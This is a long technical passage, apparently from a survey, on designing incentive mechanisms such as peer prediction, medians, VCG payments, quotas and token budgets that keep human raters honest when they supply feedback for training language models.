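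With the earlier probabilities, two honest raters agree on a shared comparison 70% of the time. On two unrelated comparisons, their answers match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Each rater therefore expects 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 points.

| What the two raters do | Expected score for plain agreement | Expected score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Both always name the first response | 1.00 | 0 |
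| Both toss a coin | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is honest, one always names the first | 0.55 | 0 |
| One is honest, one reverses his answers | 0.30 | −0.195 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.70 | 0.195 |

Everyone giving the same answer is still an equilibrium, but it now earns raters no reward. Raters can match the reward for honesty only if they all reverse their answers, and no method can tell this apart from honesty from the answers alone. This is unlikely, though, since the raters would have to agree on it.

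Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement method extends this approach to questions with more than two answers. The developer must know which answers tend to go together, but not how strongly. In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the condition for honesty to be strictly best is that no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. With two answers, it is enough that raters agree more often than they would by chance.

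The method also requires that the comparisons be independent and look alike in advance, and that each rater use the same strategy on all of them. A rater's utility must be linear in his score, which rules out bonuses for reaching a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) studies a stricter condition, that honesty must improve the whole distribution of a rater's scores. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, even if his utility isn't linear.

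Raters may also agree for the wrong reason. If they all pick the longer response without reading either, they always agree on shared comparisons but only about half the time on unrelated ones, so they earn about 0.5 points instead of 0.195. Shnayder and colleagues attribute this objection to Gao and co-authors, who suggested checking a random sample of answers against the truth instead.

### Comparisons between responses

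Correlated agreement doesn't suit preference data very well, because comparisons among the same responses are related. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, he probably prefers A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this into a score. To pay a rater who compared A with B, the system finds a third response C, a second rater who compared C with B, and a third rater who compared C with A. Code each answer as 1 if the rater prefers the first-named response and −1 if not. The payment is

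(his answer × the second rater's) − (his answer × the third rater's)

which can be 2, 0 or −2. If he prefers A to B, that suggests A is strong and B is weak. C is then more likely to beat B than to beat A, so his answer should match the second rater's more often than the third's.

For example, suppose all six rankings of A, B and C are equally likely, and each rater names the better response 80% of the time. If the first rater prefers A to B, the second rater prefers C to B with probability 0.56, while the third prefers C to A with probability 0.44. An honest answer therefore earns 2 × (0.56 − 0.44) = 0.24 on average, and a lie earns −0.24. If the other two raters answer without reading the responses, the first rater earns zero on average whatever he reports.

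Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium and that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers. The developer doesn't need to know any probabilities but does need comparisons that form triangles, which can increase the number of comparisons up to sixfold. They also show that this is essentially the only payment that works whenever the second rater is more likely than the third to agree with the first.

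Chen and colleagues tested the payment rule on an existing Japanese survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. Their main test used 249 women of similar age and background, to limit differences in taste. With the real rankings, over 75% would have received a positive payment, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. A person who answered at random while the rest were honest would also have done worse. But the payments were calculated afterwards, so nobody had a reason to lie, and the test gives little evidence of how people would behave if they were paid this way.

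The main assumption is that raters have similar tastes. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for judging the quality of language-model responses but not for politics. In their example, the system scores a buyer who likes new technology against two who prefer cheap and reliable phones, so she might do better by hiding her preferences. A developer who wants to represent minority tastes should therefore not use this score to set weights. The proof also excludes raters who want to influence the final ranking.

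*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. The method scores a participant by how much its answer helps an expert predict another participant's answer. The paper reports that this resists deception by strong models even when supervision is weak.

### Using peer scores to update weights

A developer can turn any of these scores into a loss between 0 and 1 and use it in the multiplicative update. For correlated agreement, the loss is (1 − score)/2. An honest rater with honest peers expects a loss of about 0.40, and one who ignores the responses expects 0.50. The next weight is linear in the score, so honesty still maximises a rater's expected next weight if the other raters are honest. But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, because it may not be the best choice if they aren't.

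The weights can still favour the more accurate raters. Suppose each rater's mistakes are independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed, and equally likely in both directions. A rater's expected score against a given honest peer is then proportional to 1 − 2e, where e is the rater's error rate. A rater who is right 90% of the time therefore has twice the expected score of one who is right 70% of the time. But if most raters share a bias towards longer responses, the system will give more weight to those who share it, and regret against the truth can grow linearly.

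*Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction* (2019) runs standard learning algorithms on peer scores over many rounds and bounds their regret against the unseen truth, under a condition called peer calibration. The bound cannot cover the usual worst-case setting, in which the outcomes can be anything. A regret bound also doesn't make raters honest, since a standard algorithm such as Hedge rewards exaggeration even when the system observes every outcome.

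Liu and Chen come closer to a proper score. They treat another rater's answer as a noisy outcome and estimate its error rates from three frequencies: how often a rater answers 1, how often two raters both answer 1 on the same comparison, and how often three do. Suppose the true answer is 1 in 60% of comparisons, and raters get 20% of those wrong and 10% of the others. The frequencies are then 52%, 38.8% and 30.8%. The system calculates the error rates from these frequencies and uses them to correct the score. If everyone always answers 1, all three frequencies are 100%, which shows that the answers contain no information, and the system gives everyone zero.

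With enough raters and comparisons, honesty is a rater's best strategy whatever strategies the others use, and strictly best if the others' answers are informative. The raters' mistakes must be independent, and each rater must use one strategy throughout. Liu and Chen prove that no mechanism without outcomes can make honesty strictly dominant if raters may change strategy from one comparison to the next. The developer must also know whether 1 or 0 is the more common true answer. In preference data, neither is more common if the developer shuffles the order of the responses. Liu and Chen suggest adding comparisons with known answers to make one answer more common.

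Repeated rounds also give raters new ways to exploit a peer score. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies a version of correlated agreement that penalizes a rater when his answer in this round matches his peer's answer in the previous round. In this model, he has already seen that answer and can avoid the penalty entirely by always saying the opposite. This earns him 0.495 points per round in the earlier example, compared with 0.195 for honesty. A developer should therefore choose the penalty comparison at random from answers the rater has not seen.

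Feng and colleagues instead study raters who learn by trial and error. They prove that no peer score based on a fixed number of recent rounds leads all no-regret learners to honesty, because two raters can settle on a sequence of answers that ignores the responses and still have no regret. They do prove convergence for a narrower group of learners, who choose among fixed strategies only by the total reward each would have earned and eventually stick to the best one. Under correlated agreement, two such raters end up either both honest or both reversing every answer. The developer could tell which has happened from a few comparisons with known answers.

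## When raters care about what the model does

Scoring a rater against outcomes or other people's answers gives him a reason to be accurate. But he may also care what the model does. A driver on Route A, for instance, might want the navigation service to report congestion there so that it sends other cars elsewhere.

### A rater with two motives

Suppose a rater gains v for every unit by which the aggregate A rises in this round. His share is s, so his report r contributes s·r to A. He also values his later weight, and V is what all of it would be worth to him if he lost nothing this round. Under Hao and Duan's update, reporting r instead of his belief q costs him αV·(r − q)². Leaving out the terms he cannot change, he maximises

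v·s·r − αV·(r − q)²

The gain rises steadily with r, while the cost is almost flat near q. Any rater with a positive v therefore exaggerates at least a little. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = q + v·s / (2αV)

with a cap at 1. If he wants the aggregate to fall, v is negative and he reports less than he believes.

Suppose a rater has a belief of 0.6 and a share of 0.2. Let α be 0.05 and v be 1, and suppose his later weight is worth 0.1 for each remaining round.

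| Rounds still to come | V | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 50 or fewer | 5 or less | 1 |

A rater who cares about what the model does distorts his reports more as the rounds run out, because he has less future weight to protect. In the last round he has a good reason to report 1, whereas a rater who cares only about his weight would be indifferent.

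Large shares make the problem worse. The rater moves the aggregate by his share times his exaggeration. This product is v·s²/(2αV), so doubling his share quadruples his effect until he reaches the cap. Because accurate raters gain share over time, an accurate rater with a stake in the answer can distort the aggregate the most.

V can also fall sharply long before the last round. Suppose the developer pays 1 per unit of weight in every round, and the rater has a stake of v = 1 in a single question. With five equally accurate raters, 500 rounds and Hao and Duan's α, a rater who expects to lose 0.24 per round has only about 7.5% of his starting weight after 200 rounds. His V has fallen from 78 to 6, although 300 rounds remain. His share of the total weight is still 0.2, because the other raters' weights have fallen too. If his belief is 0.6, he reports about 0.62 when the question comes in round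 1 and 0.92 when it comes in round 201. The developer could prevent this by raising the pay per unit of weight on a schedule announced in advance. Raters who care only about pay would still report truthfully, because the backward-induction proof allows some rounds to count for more than others.

Paying raters more for accuracy raises V and so reduces exaggeration, but never to zero. A developer who expects raters to care strongly about what the model does needs rules that work when raters report only to influence the model.

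### Why averages invite exaggeration

Now suppose there is no outcome and the weights stay fixed. Each rater has an ideal, the value of A he would most like the system to use, and he dislikes A more the further it is from that ideal. An honest report is now his ideal rather than his belief.

Three raters with equal shares have ideals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. If all are honest, the average is 0.4. The third rater prefers 0.5, and can get it by reporting 1. The other two respond by reporting 0, and the average falls to 0.33. Nobody can now gain by changing his report, so this is an equilibrium. The developer receives 0, 0 and 1, and cannot tell whether the third rater wanted 0.7 or 0.95.

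If the others average m, a rater with ideal p and share s gets exactly what he wants by reporting

m + (p − m)/s

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The smaller his share, the more he has to exaggerate. In a group of 100 equal raters, someone who wants a label only 0.01 above the others' average already reports 1.

Other ways of averaging have the same weakness. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a rule that takes the lowest probability any rater gives each response and rescales the two results to add up to 1. Suppose one rater gives the first response 0.6 and everyone else gives it 0.2. If everyone reports honestly, the aggregate is one third. The first rater can raise it to exactly 0.6 by reporting 13/15 (about 0.87).

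### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Economists call a rule strategyproof if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone. A majority vote between two alternatives is strategyproof. A single comparison is therefore strategyproof too if each rater only names the response he prefers, the weights are fixed, and nothing else depends on his answer.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that with three or more alternatives, the only strategyproof voting rules are dictatorships, which always pick one particular voter's favourite. The theorem applies if voters may have any ranking, every alternative can win, and the rule doesn't use chance.

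The theorem applies to training a model because many comparisons together determine one result. Siththaranjan and co-authors showed that standard reward modelling implicitly uses the Borda count when people have different hidden tastes. If the system compares every pair equally often, the Borda count ranks responses by the share of their comparisons that they win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recounts the Borda result and notes that it gives annotators reasons to misreport.

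Suppose three raters prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. If everyone is honest, A wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. If the two raters who like B best instead claim to prefer C to A, A's win rate falls to 60% and B's stays at 70%, so the reward model gives B the highest score.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, including Condorcet-consistent ones, which choose a response whenever it beats every other one head to head. The lie in this example fails under such a rule, because A still beats both B and C by three votes to two. But the theorem also applies to Condorcet-consistent rules, so raters can gain by lying in some other case.

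### The median

The theorem assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order, but when the outcome is a label between 0 and 1, their preferences are often more restricted. Preferences are single-peaked if a person has one ideal point and likes the result less as it moves away from that point in either direction. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that taking the median of the reports is strategyproof for such preferences.

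With ideals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the median is 0.3. The third rater would like a higher label, but reporting 1 leaves the median at 0.3. He can change the result only by reporting less than 0.3, which moves it further from his ideal. Similarly, the first rater wants a lower label but can change the result only by reporting more than 0.3, which raises it. The second rater already has the label he wants. No group of raters can lie together in a way that makes every member better off.

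Moulin also described a larger family of strategyproof rules, now known as generalised medians. The designer adds fixed votes, often called phantoms, to the raters' reports and takes the median of the whole list. A developer could use phantoms to protect a default. With three raters and two phantoms at 0.5, the label stays at 0.5 unless all three raters want to move it in the same direction.

Phantoms can also reproduce the average of exaggerated reports. If the developer adds phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3 to honest reports of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the median of the five numbers is 1/3, the same as the average after everybody had exaggerated. The two match for any three ideals, and for N equal raters with phantoms at 1/N, 2/N and so on up to (N−1)/N. The developer can therefore reach the same label and also learn the raters' true ideals, as the revelation principle implies.

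If raters have unequal weights, the aggregator can take a weighted median of their reports, a value with at most half of the total weight below it and at most half above it. This rule is strategyproof if the reports don't affect the weights, but a rater with more than half of the weight decides every label alone.

A rater with two motives can still misreport his belief under a median. If he believes 0.6 but wants the label as high as possible, he reports his ideal label, which is 1. A developer who needs both forecasts and wishes should ask for them separately, score only the forecasts, and use a median only for the wishes.

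### Two verdicts on the same median

In their 2024 paper, Hao and Duan call the median untruthful when raters report repeatedly. They state that all reports converge at equilibrium on one arbitrary point, which may not be anyone's real preference. In 2026, they credit Moulin's result and object only to the median's regret.

The two verdicts rest on different assumptions about what raters want. In the 2024 argument, each rater wants the system to choose his own report as the median. With five raters whose ideals are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, an honest report of 0.9 is never the median, so a rater with that ideal who wants to be chosen would rather report 0.5, where he has a chance. Moulin's raters care only about the label, so he would gain nothing from this if he were one of them, because the label would be 0.5 either way.

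The user in the 2024 paper who gives extreme ratings cares about the overall rating, much as Moulin assumes, and such a user can't gain by misreporting under the median. If raters instead want total weight, as in the 2026 paper, the median gives them no weight to compete for, so honesty is as good as any other report. One sentence in the 2026 paper still groups the median with schemes that suffer from untruthful feedback, which seems to be left over from the earlier version.

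The complaint about regret is correct for forecasts. If one rater is always right and two always say 0.5, the median is always 0.5 and the system loses 0.25 per round, while the best rater loses nothing. A plain average would lose 0.11. Regret has no meaning for wishes because there is no outcome to compare them with.

### Charging raters for their influence

The median ignores how strongly people feel. Payments can take this into account and make even the average truthful. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It chooses the result with the highest total reported value, and charges each person for the loss that his participation causes the others:

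payment = (others' total value if he had not taken part) − (others' total value from the chosen result)

Suppose the earlier raters, with ideals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, each suffer a loss of $100 times the squared distance between the label and their ideal. The label with the smallest total loss is the average, 0.4. Without the third rater, the label would have been 0.25, and the other two would have lost $0.50 in total. At 0.4 they lose $5, so the third rater pays the difference of $4.50.

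| Third rater's report | Label | His loss from the label | His payment | Total cost to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.4 | $9.00 | $4.50 | $13.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | $4.00 | $12.50 | $16.50 |

Exaggerating still moves the label towards a rater's ideal, but the extra payment exceeds what he gains. Apart from an amount he cannot influence, his loss plus his payment equals his own loss plus everyone else's. The honest average minimises that sum, so he has no reason to distort it, whatever the others report.

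Hired raters will not expect to pay the developer, but the developer can also pay each of them a fixed fee. The fee doesn't depend on their reports, so it doesn't change their incentives. It is harder to justify the assumptions that each rater can put a money value on the label and that a dollar matters equally to all of them.

VCG is also vulnerable to collusion, unlike the median. If the first two raters each report 0.1 less than their ideals, the label falls to 0.33. The first rater's total cost drops from $6.00 to $4.50 and the second's from $1.50 to $1.00, while the third rater is worse off.

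Park and colleagues use the same idea for raters who assign probabilities to any number of responses. The aggregate is the distribution with the smallest total distance from the reports, and each rater pays for how much his report increases the others' total distance from the aggregate. They prove that this makes honesty a dominant strategy. (The printed payment formula has the rater's own report where the others' reports should be.) The aggregate depends on how the designer measures distance. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, gives a geometric mean. They suggest that a government could impose the charges as a tax, or that a large AI company could deduct them from raters' pay. Their experiments test how well reward models fit different people, but not whether the charges make raters more honest.

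### Payments for fine-tuning

Raters usually care most about the finished model. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that share one model, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores every possible response. The provider then trains the language model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

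They prove that without payments, a group almost always gains by lying. If a group values some responses more than others and gives every response a positive score, it gains by understating the score of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report.

An example with two groups of one person each shows how. The initial model produces each of two possible responses half of the time. The first group scores them 1 and 0.5, and the second scores them 0.5 and 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial model.

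| First group's report | Probability of its favourite | Its value from the model | VCG payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (honest) | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.62 | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

The lie raises the first group's value by 0.061 but its payment by 0.091. The payment is a version of VCG that also counts the training penalty. Sun and colleagues prove that, with this payment, reporting both preferences and size honestly is a dominant strategy for every group, and that no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it.

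They also show that the provider has little choice about the payment. For the usual training penalties, any other payment that makes honest reporting a group's best choice can differ from this one only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. If the system reads each reported score with an error of at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences.

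The main drawback is the computing power required. To charge a group, the provider has to know what model the others would have received without it, which takes one additional training run per group. Sun and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The provider can look for the alternative among models saved during the main run, which needs no extra training but no longer guarantees honesty. It can also stop each additional run early, which preserves honesty but may require the provider to pay some groups instead of charging them.

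They tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight language model, with two simulated groups. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, which involved summarising Reddit posts, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted general quality. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate how far its tastes differed from the other group's. Both lies helped the group when it wasn't charged for its report, but honesty was best in every case once it had to pay. The test confirms that the calculation works on real model outputs, at least when the provider chooses from a limited set of blended models. It involved no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would understand or accept the charges.

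### Strategyproof training without payments

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study whether raters can be induced to report honestly without payments. In their setup, each rater labels a fixed set of comparisons and wants the final model to score highly by his own reward function, which is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as length or formality.

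They first show that existing methods are open to manipulation. Suppose one rater cares only about feature 1 and another only about feature 2. Response a has half a unit of each feature, while b has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. Honest reports give a total reward of 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the system picks a, and the first rater gets 0.5. If he pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as he likes feature 1, the reported total for a drops to 0.5 while b's stays at 0.75, so the system picks b and he gets 0.75. In a more extreme example, a single rater destroys almost all of the group's benefit by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

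Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, however, that in the worst case a strategyproof method with N raters achieves at most 1/N of the best possible total reward, no matter how much data it has. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the only strategyproof method is a dictatorship, where one rater's favourite always wins. Suppose there are ten raters, and the dictator's favourite response is worth 1 to him and almost nothing to the rest. Another response is worth 1 to each of the other nine and nearly 1 to him. The method still chooses his favourite, for a total reward of about 1 when nearly 10 was available.

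Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help if all ten raters have different favourites but share a second choice they like almost as much, because the lottery never selects the shared choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues use another theorem of Gibbard's to extend the bound to every randomised method. That theorem concerns rules that are strategyproof for all strengths of preference consistent with a ranking, but the paper's construction fixes one set of strengths. The argument for randomised methods therefore seems incomplete, although the one for deterministic methods holds.

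To avoid the bound, they assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Their method, the pessimistic median, has three steps:

1. It estimates each rater's reward function from his own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median across raters of the weight they put on it.
3. It chooses the model that does best under the least favourable median within the margins of error.

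If the system knew the raters' functions exactly, this method would be strategyproof. The model would have as much of a feature as possible if the median weight were positive and as little as possible if it were negative, so the method would amount to a majority vote on each feature. A rater who wanted more of a feature could only hurt himself by claiming to want less.

With real data, estimation errors can flip a median and create small incentives to lie. The bound on a rater's gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Each rater's comparisons must cover all the kinds of behaviour that his reports might bring about. The bound on lost reward also contains a term that grows with the number of raters. To keep that term constant when the number of raters doubles, the developer needs four times as many comparisons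 from each rater.

The guarantee applies only if the developer can adjust the model's features independently. In real models, features are often linked. For example, a more cautious model may also be less informative.

The other condition concerns the distribution of tastes. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the method approaches the highest total reward as raters and data increase, because the median approaches the average. This is correct if tastes are spread symmetrically, but their lemma doesn't assume symmetry, and it fails for lopsided groups. Suppose 40% of raters gain 1 from a more formal style and 60% lose 0.5. Per 100 people, formality produces gains of 40 and losses of 30, so it raises the total reward. But the median weight is negative, so the method chooses informality no matter how many raters there are. A VCG payment would let the 40% show how much they care.

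*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents payments and strategyproof training as alternative ways to get honest reports. A developer who can charge or pay groups gets the better model. Without payments, the developer has to accept some loss in model quality to keep reports honest.

### Menus, issues and lotteries

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for strategyproof rules in a similar setting. It describes a model by its impacts on people, and each participant's welfare is a weighted sum of those impacts. Participants therefore value a lottery between models the same as its average impact, which makes rules that use chance easier to analyse. The paper also requires unanimity, meaning that if all participants have the same preferences, the rule picks what they all consider best.

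The paper studies three kinds of rule from older work. In an option-set rule, the other participants' reports determine a menu of possible results, and each person receives his favourite. He cannot change the menu, so he has no reason to lie. Voting by issues settles each impact separately, much as the pessimistic median settles each feature separately. A random dictatorship picks one participant at random and follows his preferences.

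With a random dictatorship, the system could draw one rater for each comparison, with probability equal to his share of the total weight, and use his report as the label. The expected label is then the weighted average of the reports. A rater who cares only about the label for that comparison reports his ideal label, because his report matters only when the system draws him.

But training combines thousands of such labels, and the random draws largely cancel out. A rater who cares about the finished model is again influencing an average, so he exaggerates. To keep him honest, the system would have to draw one rater for the entire model, and the other raters would have no influence.

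### Quotas that link decisions

Repeated rounds offer another way to get raters to reveal how much they care without paying them. In 2007, the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed how to do this by linking many decisions. A developer who knows how often to expect each kind of preference from a rater can require the rater's reports to match those frequencies.

Suppose two raters disagree on every comparison. Each cares strongly about half of them, where getting his way is worth 3, and mildly about the rest, where it is worth 1. If the system favours whoever claims to care more, both always claim to care strongly. Every comparison is then a tie decided by a coin toss, and each rater gets an average of 1 per comparison.

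Now the developer groups 100 comparisons and has each rater mark exactly 50 of them as strong. A rater who marks a mild preference as strong has one fewer mark for a comparison he cares about, so he saves his marks for those. If both raters do this, each gets 1.25 per comparison on average, a quarter more than before.

The quota forces a few false reports. A rater who cares strongly about 55 of the 100 comparisons must mark 5 of them as mild. The typical deviation is about 5 for 100 comparisons (5%) and about 50 for 10,000 (0.5%). Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of linked decisions grows, near-truthful behaviour becomes an equilibrium and the results approach the efficient ones.

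A developer could apply a quota to probability reports by limiting how many can be above 0.9 or below 0.1. This would stop a rater from answering 0 or 1 every time. But several conditions have to hold:

- The developer must know the right frequencies. A rater with unusually strong views on most topics would have to hide them.
- Preferences must be independent from one comparison to the next, and between raters. Someone who wants every response to be less formal has one wish that runs through all the comparisons.
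- There must be many comparisons, and the rater should see them together. If they arrive one at a time, he has to guess how many marks to save, and his last few reports may reflect only what is left of his quota.

### The dynamic pivot mechanism

A label can affect the model long after the round in which the rater gave it. Charging VCG payments for each round separately therefore misses part of the harm to other raters. Suppose a developer chooses between a formal and a casual style, and the choice lasts for two weeks. One rater values the formal style at $4 a week, and the others together value the casual one at $5 a week, so casual is the better choice. But if the first rater claims $6 a week and pays only for the harm in the first week, he gets a style worth $8 to him for $5.

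In each round of the dynamic pivot mechanism, which Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki published in 2010, a rater pays for the loss his presence causes the others in that round, plus the loss it causes them later through that round's decision. Ignoring discounting, the rater in the example would pay $10, so the lie would cost him $2.

Under this mechanism, honesty is a best response in every round and after any history, provided that the other raters are honest from then on. This guarantee is weaker than honesty being a dominant strategy. Each rater must also value money in the same way throughout, and his private information must develop independently of the others', apart from the effect of the system's decisions. He can still learn over time, for example by finding out what he likes as the model changes.

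The developer must also work out the best plan for all future rounds, both with and without each rater. For fine-tuning, this would take a lot of computation. Calculating even Sun and colleagues' simpler payments would take 100 additional training runs for five groups over 20 rounds, before counting any effects on later rounds.

### Artificial currencies

A developer who doesn't want to handle money can give each rater a budget of tokens that can only be spent on influencing labels. A rater who exaggerates in a round that matters little to him has fewer tokens left for a round that matters more.

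Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer showed in 2021 how to convert one-round payment mechanisms into repeated ones that use such a currency. The gain from lying and the loss in performance both become negligible over many rounds. Tokens are more flexible than quotas because a rater can spend many on one comparison and very few on the next.

As with a quota, the developer must have a good idea of how raters' preferences vary to set the budgets. Raters have to stay for a long time and care about later rounds almost as much as the current one. They must not be able to buy tokens from each other with real money or register under a second name to get another budget. The last round is a problem here too, because unspent tokens become worthless and raters spend whatever they have left, regardless of how much they care. A developer can avoid this by letting raters carry their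 tokens over to another project.

Accuracy weights already work partly like a currency, because the rater with two motives can give up future weight to influence the current label. The more he cares about what the model does, the more weight he gives up. But he does this by making his forecast less accurate, and the developer cannot tell whether a report of 0.8 is what he believes or was distorted to influence the label. With tokens, the rater can report his belief and separately spend tokens to influence what the model does.

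## Testing a mechanism before relying on it

The proofs of truthfulness cover a single rater who has one account, already holds a belief, and only decides what to report. Real raters can open extra accounts, make deals with each other, or answer without reading. In experiments, people sometimes misreport even when honesty would earn them the most.

### Second accounts

Under Hao and Duan's rule, a rater with a poor record gains by registering again at a weight of 1. In their 2026 simulation of five workers, the best worker is always within 0.1 of the outcome, while the worst is off by about 0.8. After 400 rounds, the update formula gives the best worker a weight of about 0.93 and the worst a weight of almost zero. If the worst worker then opened a new account with a weight of 1, that account would have 52% of the total weight, and the system's loss in the next round would rise from about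 0.004 to 0.19.

Hao and Duan's result on newcomers assumes a lower starting weight, but their mechanism has no rule to ensure it. A developer could add one, for example by giving a newcomer the weight of someone who had reported 0.5 in every past round. That weight is (1 − α/4)^n after n rounds. A rater would then gain by re-registering only if his record was worse than if he had always reported 0.5. With five raters and 500 rounds, someone who joins halfway through would start with a weight of 0.035.

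Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage. Suppose an established rater has a loss of 0.1 per round, so that his weight is 0.26 at the halfway point. Even a newcomer who is always right would need about 380 rounds to overtake him, and only 250 remain. Raters whose weight is close to the entry weight also still have a reason to gamble on extreme reports.

A rater can also run several accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If one of five raters opens four extra accounts, he starts with five of the nine equal shares of the weight. The truthfulness proof does not protect against this, because he gains influence by adding accounts, and honest reporting is still best for each one.

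If the system observes outcomes, inaccurate accounts eventually lose their influence. The regret bound grows only with the square root of ln N, where N is the number of accounts, so adding 95 fake accounts to five real raters raises the bound from 60 to 102 over 500 rounds. If the system doesn't observe outcomes, the fake accounts can form a permanent majority.

Under the Weighted-Score Update (WSU), a participant gains nothing by splitting an existing share between two accounts. If both accounts report the same number, their combined share changes exactly as a single account's would. The developer only has to make sure that opening an account doesn't add new share. He can verify identities, require a deposit, or score a newcomer's reports for a trial period before using them. If the trial has 100 comparisons that take a minute each, every extra account takes more than an hour and a half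 of work.

### Raters who pool their reports

If a developer pays raters by weight, two raters who disagree can profit by both reporting the average of their beliefs. The same strategy works in a wagering mechanism. Suppose three people each wager $10 under the weighted-score rule that Freeman and colleagues turned into WSU. The first believes 0.9, the second believes 0.3, and the third, who isn't coordinating with them, reports 0.5.

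| Outcome | Reports by the pair | First rater gets | Second rater gets | Third rater gets | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.3 (honest) | $12.40 | $7.60 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.6 | $10.30 | $10.30 | $9.40 | $20.60 |
| 0 | 0.9 and 0.3 (honest) | $5.73 | $12.93 | $11.33 | $18.67 |
| 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | $9.63 | $9.63 | $10.73 | $19.27 |

The pair gains $0.60 whatever happens, at the third rater's expense. Economists call a riskless gain of this kind arbitrage. It arises from the convexity of quadratic loss. In general, the gain is

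(the pair's wagers) × (fraction of all the money that others wagered) × (variance of the pair's beliefs)

which here is $20 × 1/3 × 0.09.

Each rater would still prefer to report honestly if he kept only what the mechanism paid him. The two can remove this incentive with a private bet in which the second rater pays the first $2.40 if the outcome is 1, and the first pays the second $3.60 if it is 0. Each then ends up with exactly $0.30 more than he would have had by reporting honestly, under either outcome.

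In this round, the deal doesn't change the label, because the three reports average 0.57 either way. But the developer loses the ability to learn who is better. Suppose one member of a pair always knows the answer and the other always believes 0.5. If both report the average of their beliefs, their shares rise and fall together, so the system can't identify which of them to follow.

A rater who can see the others' reports doesn't need a partner. If he reports their share-weighted average, his loss is lower than their average loss by the variance of their reports. Under WSU, his share therefore rises by

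α·s·(1 − s)·(variance of the others' reports)

in every round, even if he knows nothing about the question. He may sincerely believe the average once he has seen it, so this isn't necessarily a lie, but it adds no information.

The developer can prevent copying by keeping reports sealed until the round closes. He can make deals between raters harder by assigning comparisons at random from a large group. If five of 200 raters judge each comparison, a rater shares only about 2% of his comparisons with any given partner. Pairs whose reports match unusually closely are also worth checking.

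### What careful work is worth

For five raters and 100 rounds, as in Hao and Duan's 2024 simulation, the step size α is about 0.12. A rater who reports 0.1 away from his belief therefore loses about 0.12% of his next weight.

Forming a good belief takes more effort than reporting it. Suppose the developer pays $1 per unit of weight after every round, and careful reading cuts a rater's expected loss from 0.25 to 0.15. Being careful in one round raises every later weight by about 1.2%. For a rater who is careful in all the other rounds, this is worth

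w(t) × 0.012 × (value of all later weights per unit of next weight)

In round 1, his weight is 1 and the last term is about 47, so reading carefully is worth $0.56. In round 50 it is worth $0.17, and in round 100 only $0.002. If each round contains 20 comparisons, the gain per comparison is a twentieth of these amounts. So his incentive to read carefully fades long before the end, even though honest reporting remains his best choice throughout.

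Raters can also earn a lot without reading anything. Over the 100 rounds, a rater who answers 0.5 every time earns about $31, compared with about $46 for the careful rater.

One remedy is to pay the rater in proportion to 0.25 − L, where L is his loss. This gives the same incentive to be honest, but always answering 0.5 earns nothing. Suppose careful reading takes 30 seconds longer and the rater values his time at $18 an hour, so the extra effort costs him $0.15. Since reading lowers his loss by 0.1, the payment must be at least $1.50 × (0.25 − L) per comparison.

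A rater who is certain and wrong would then owe about $1.13. If the developer adds a fixed fee of $1.13 so that nobody owes money, he also pays that fee to raters who don't read. He can reduce the fee by paying raters per batch of comparisons, since gains and losses partly cancel, but a minimum on the total again encourages some raters to gamble.

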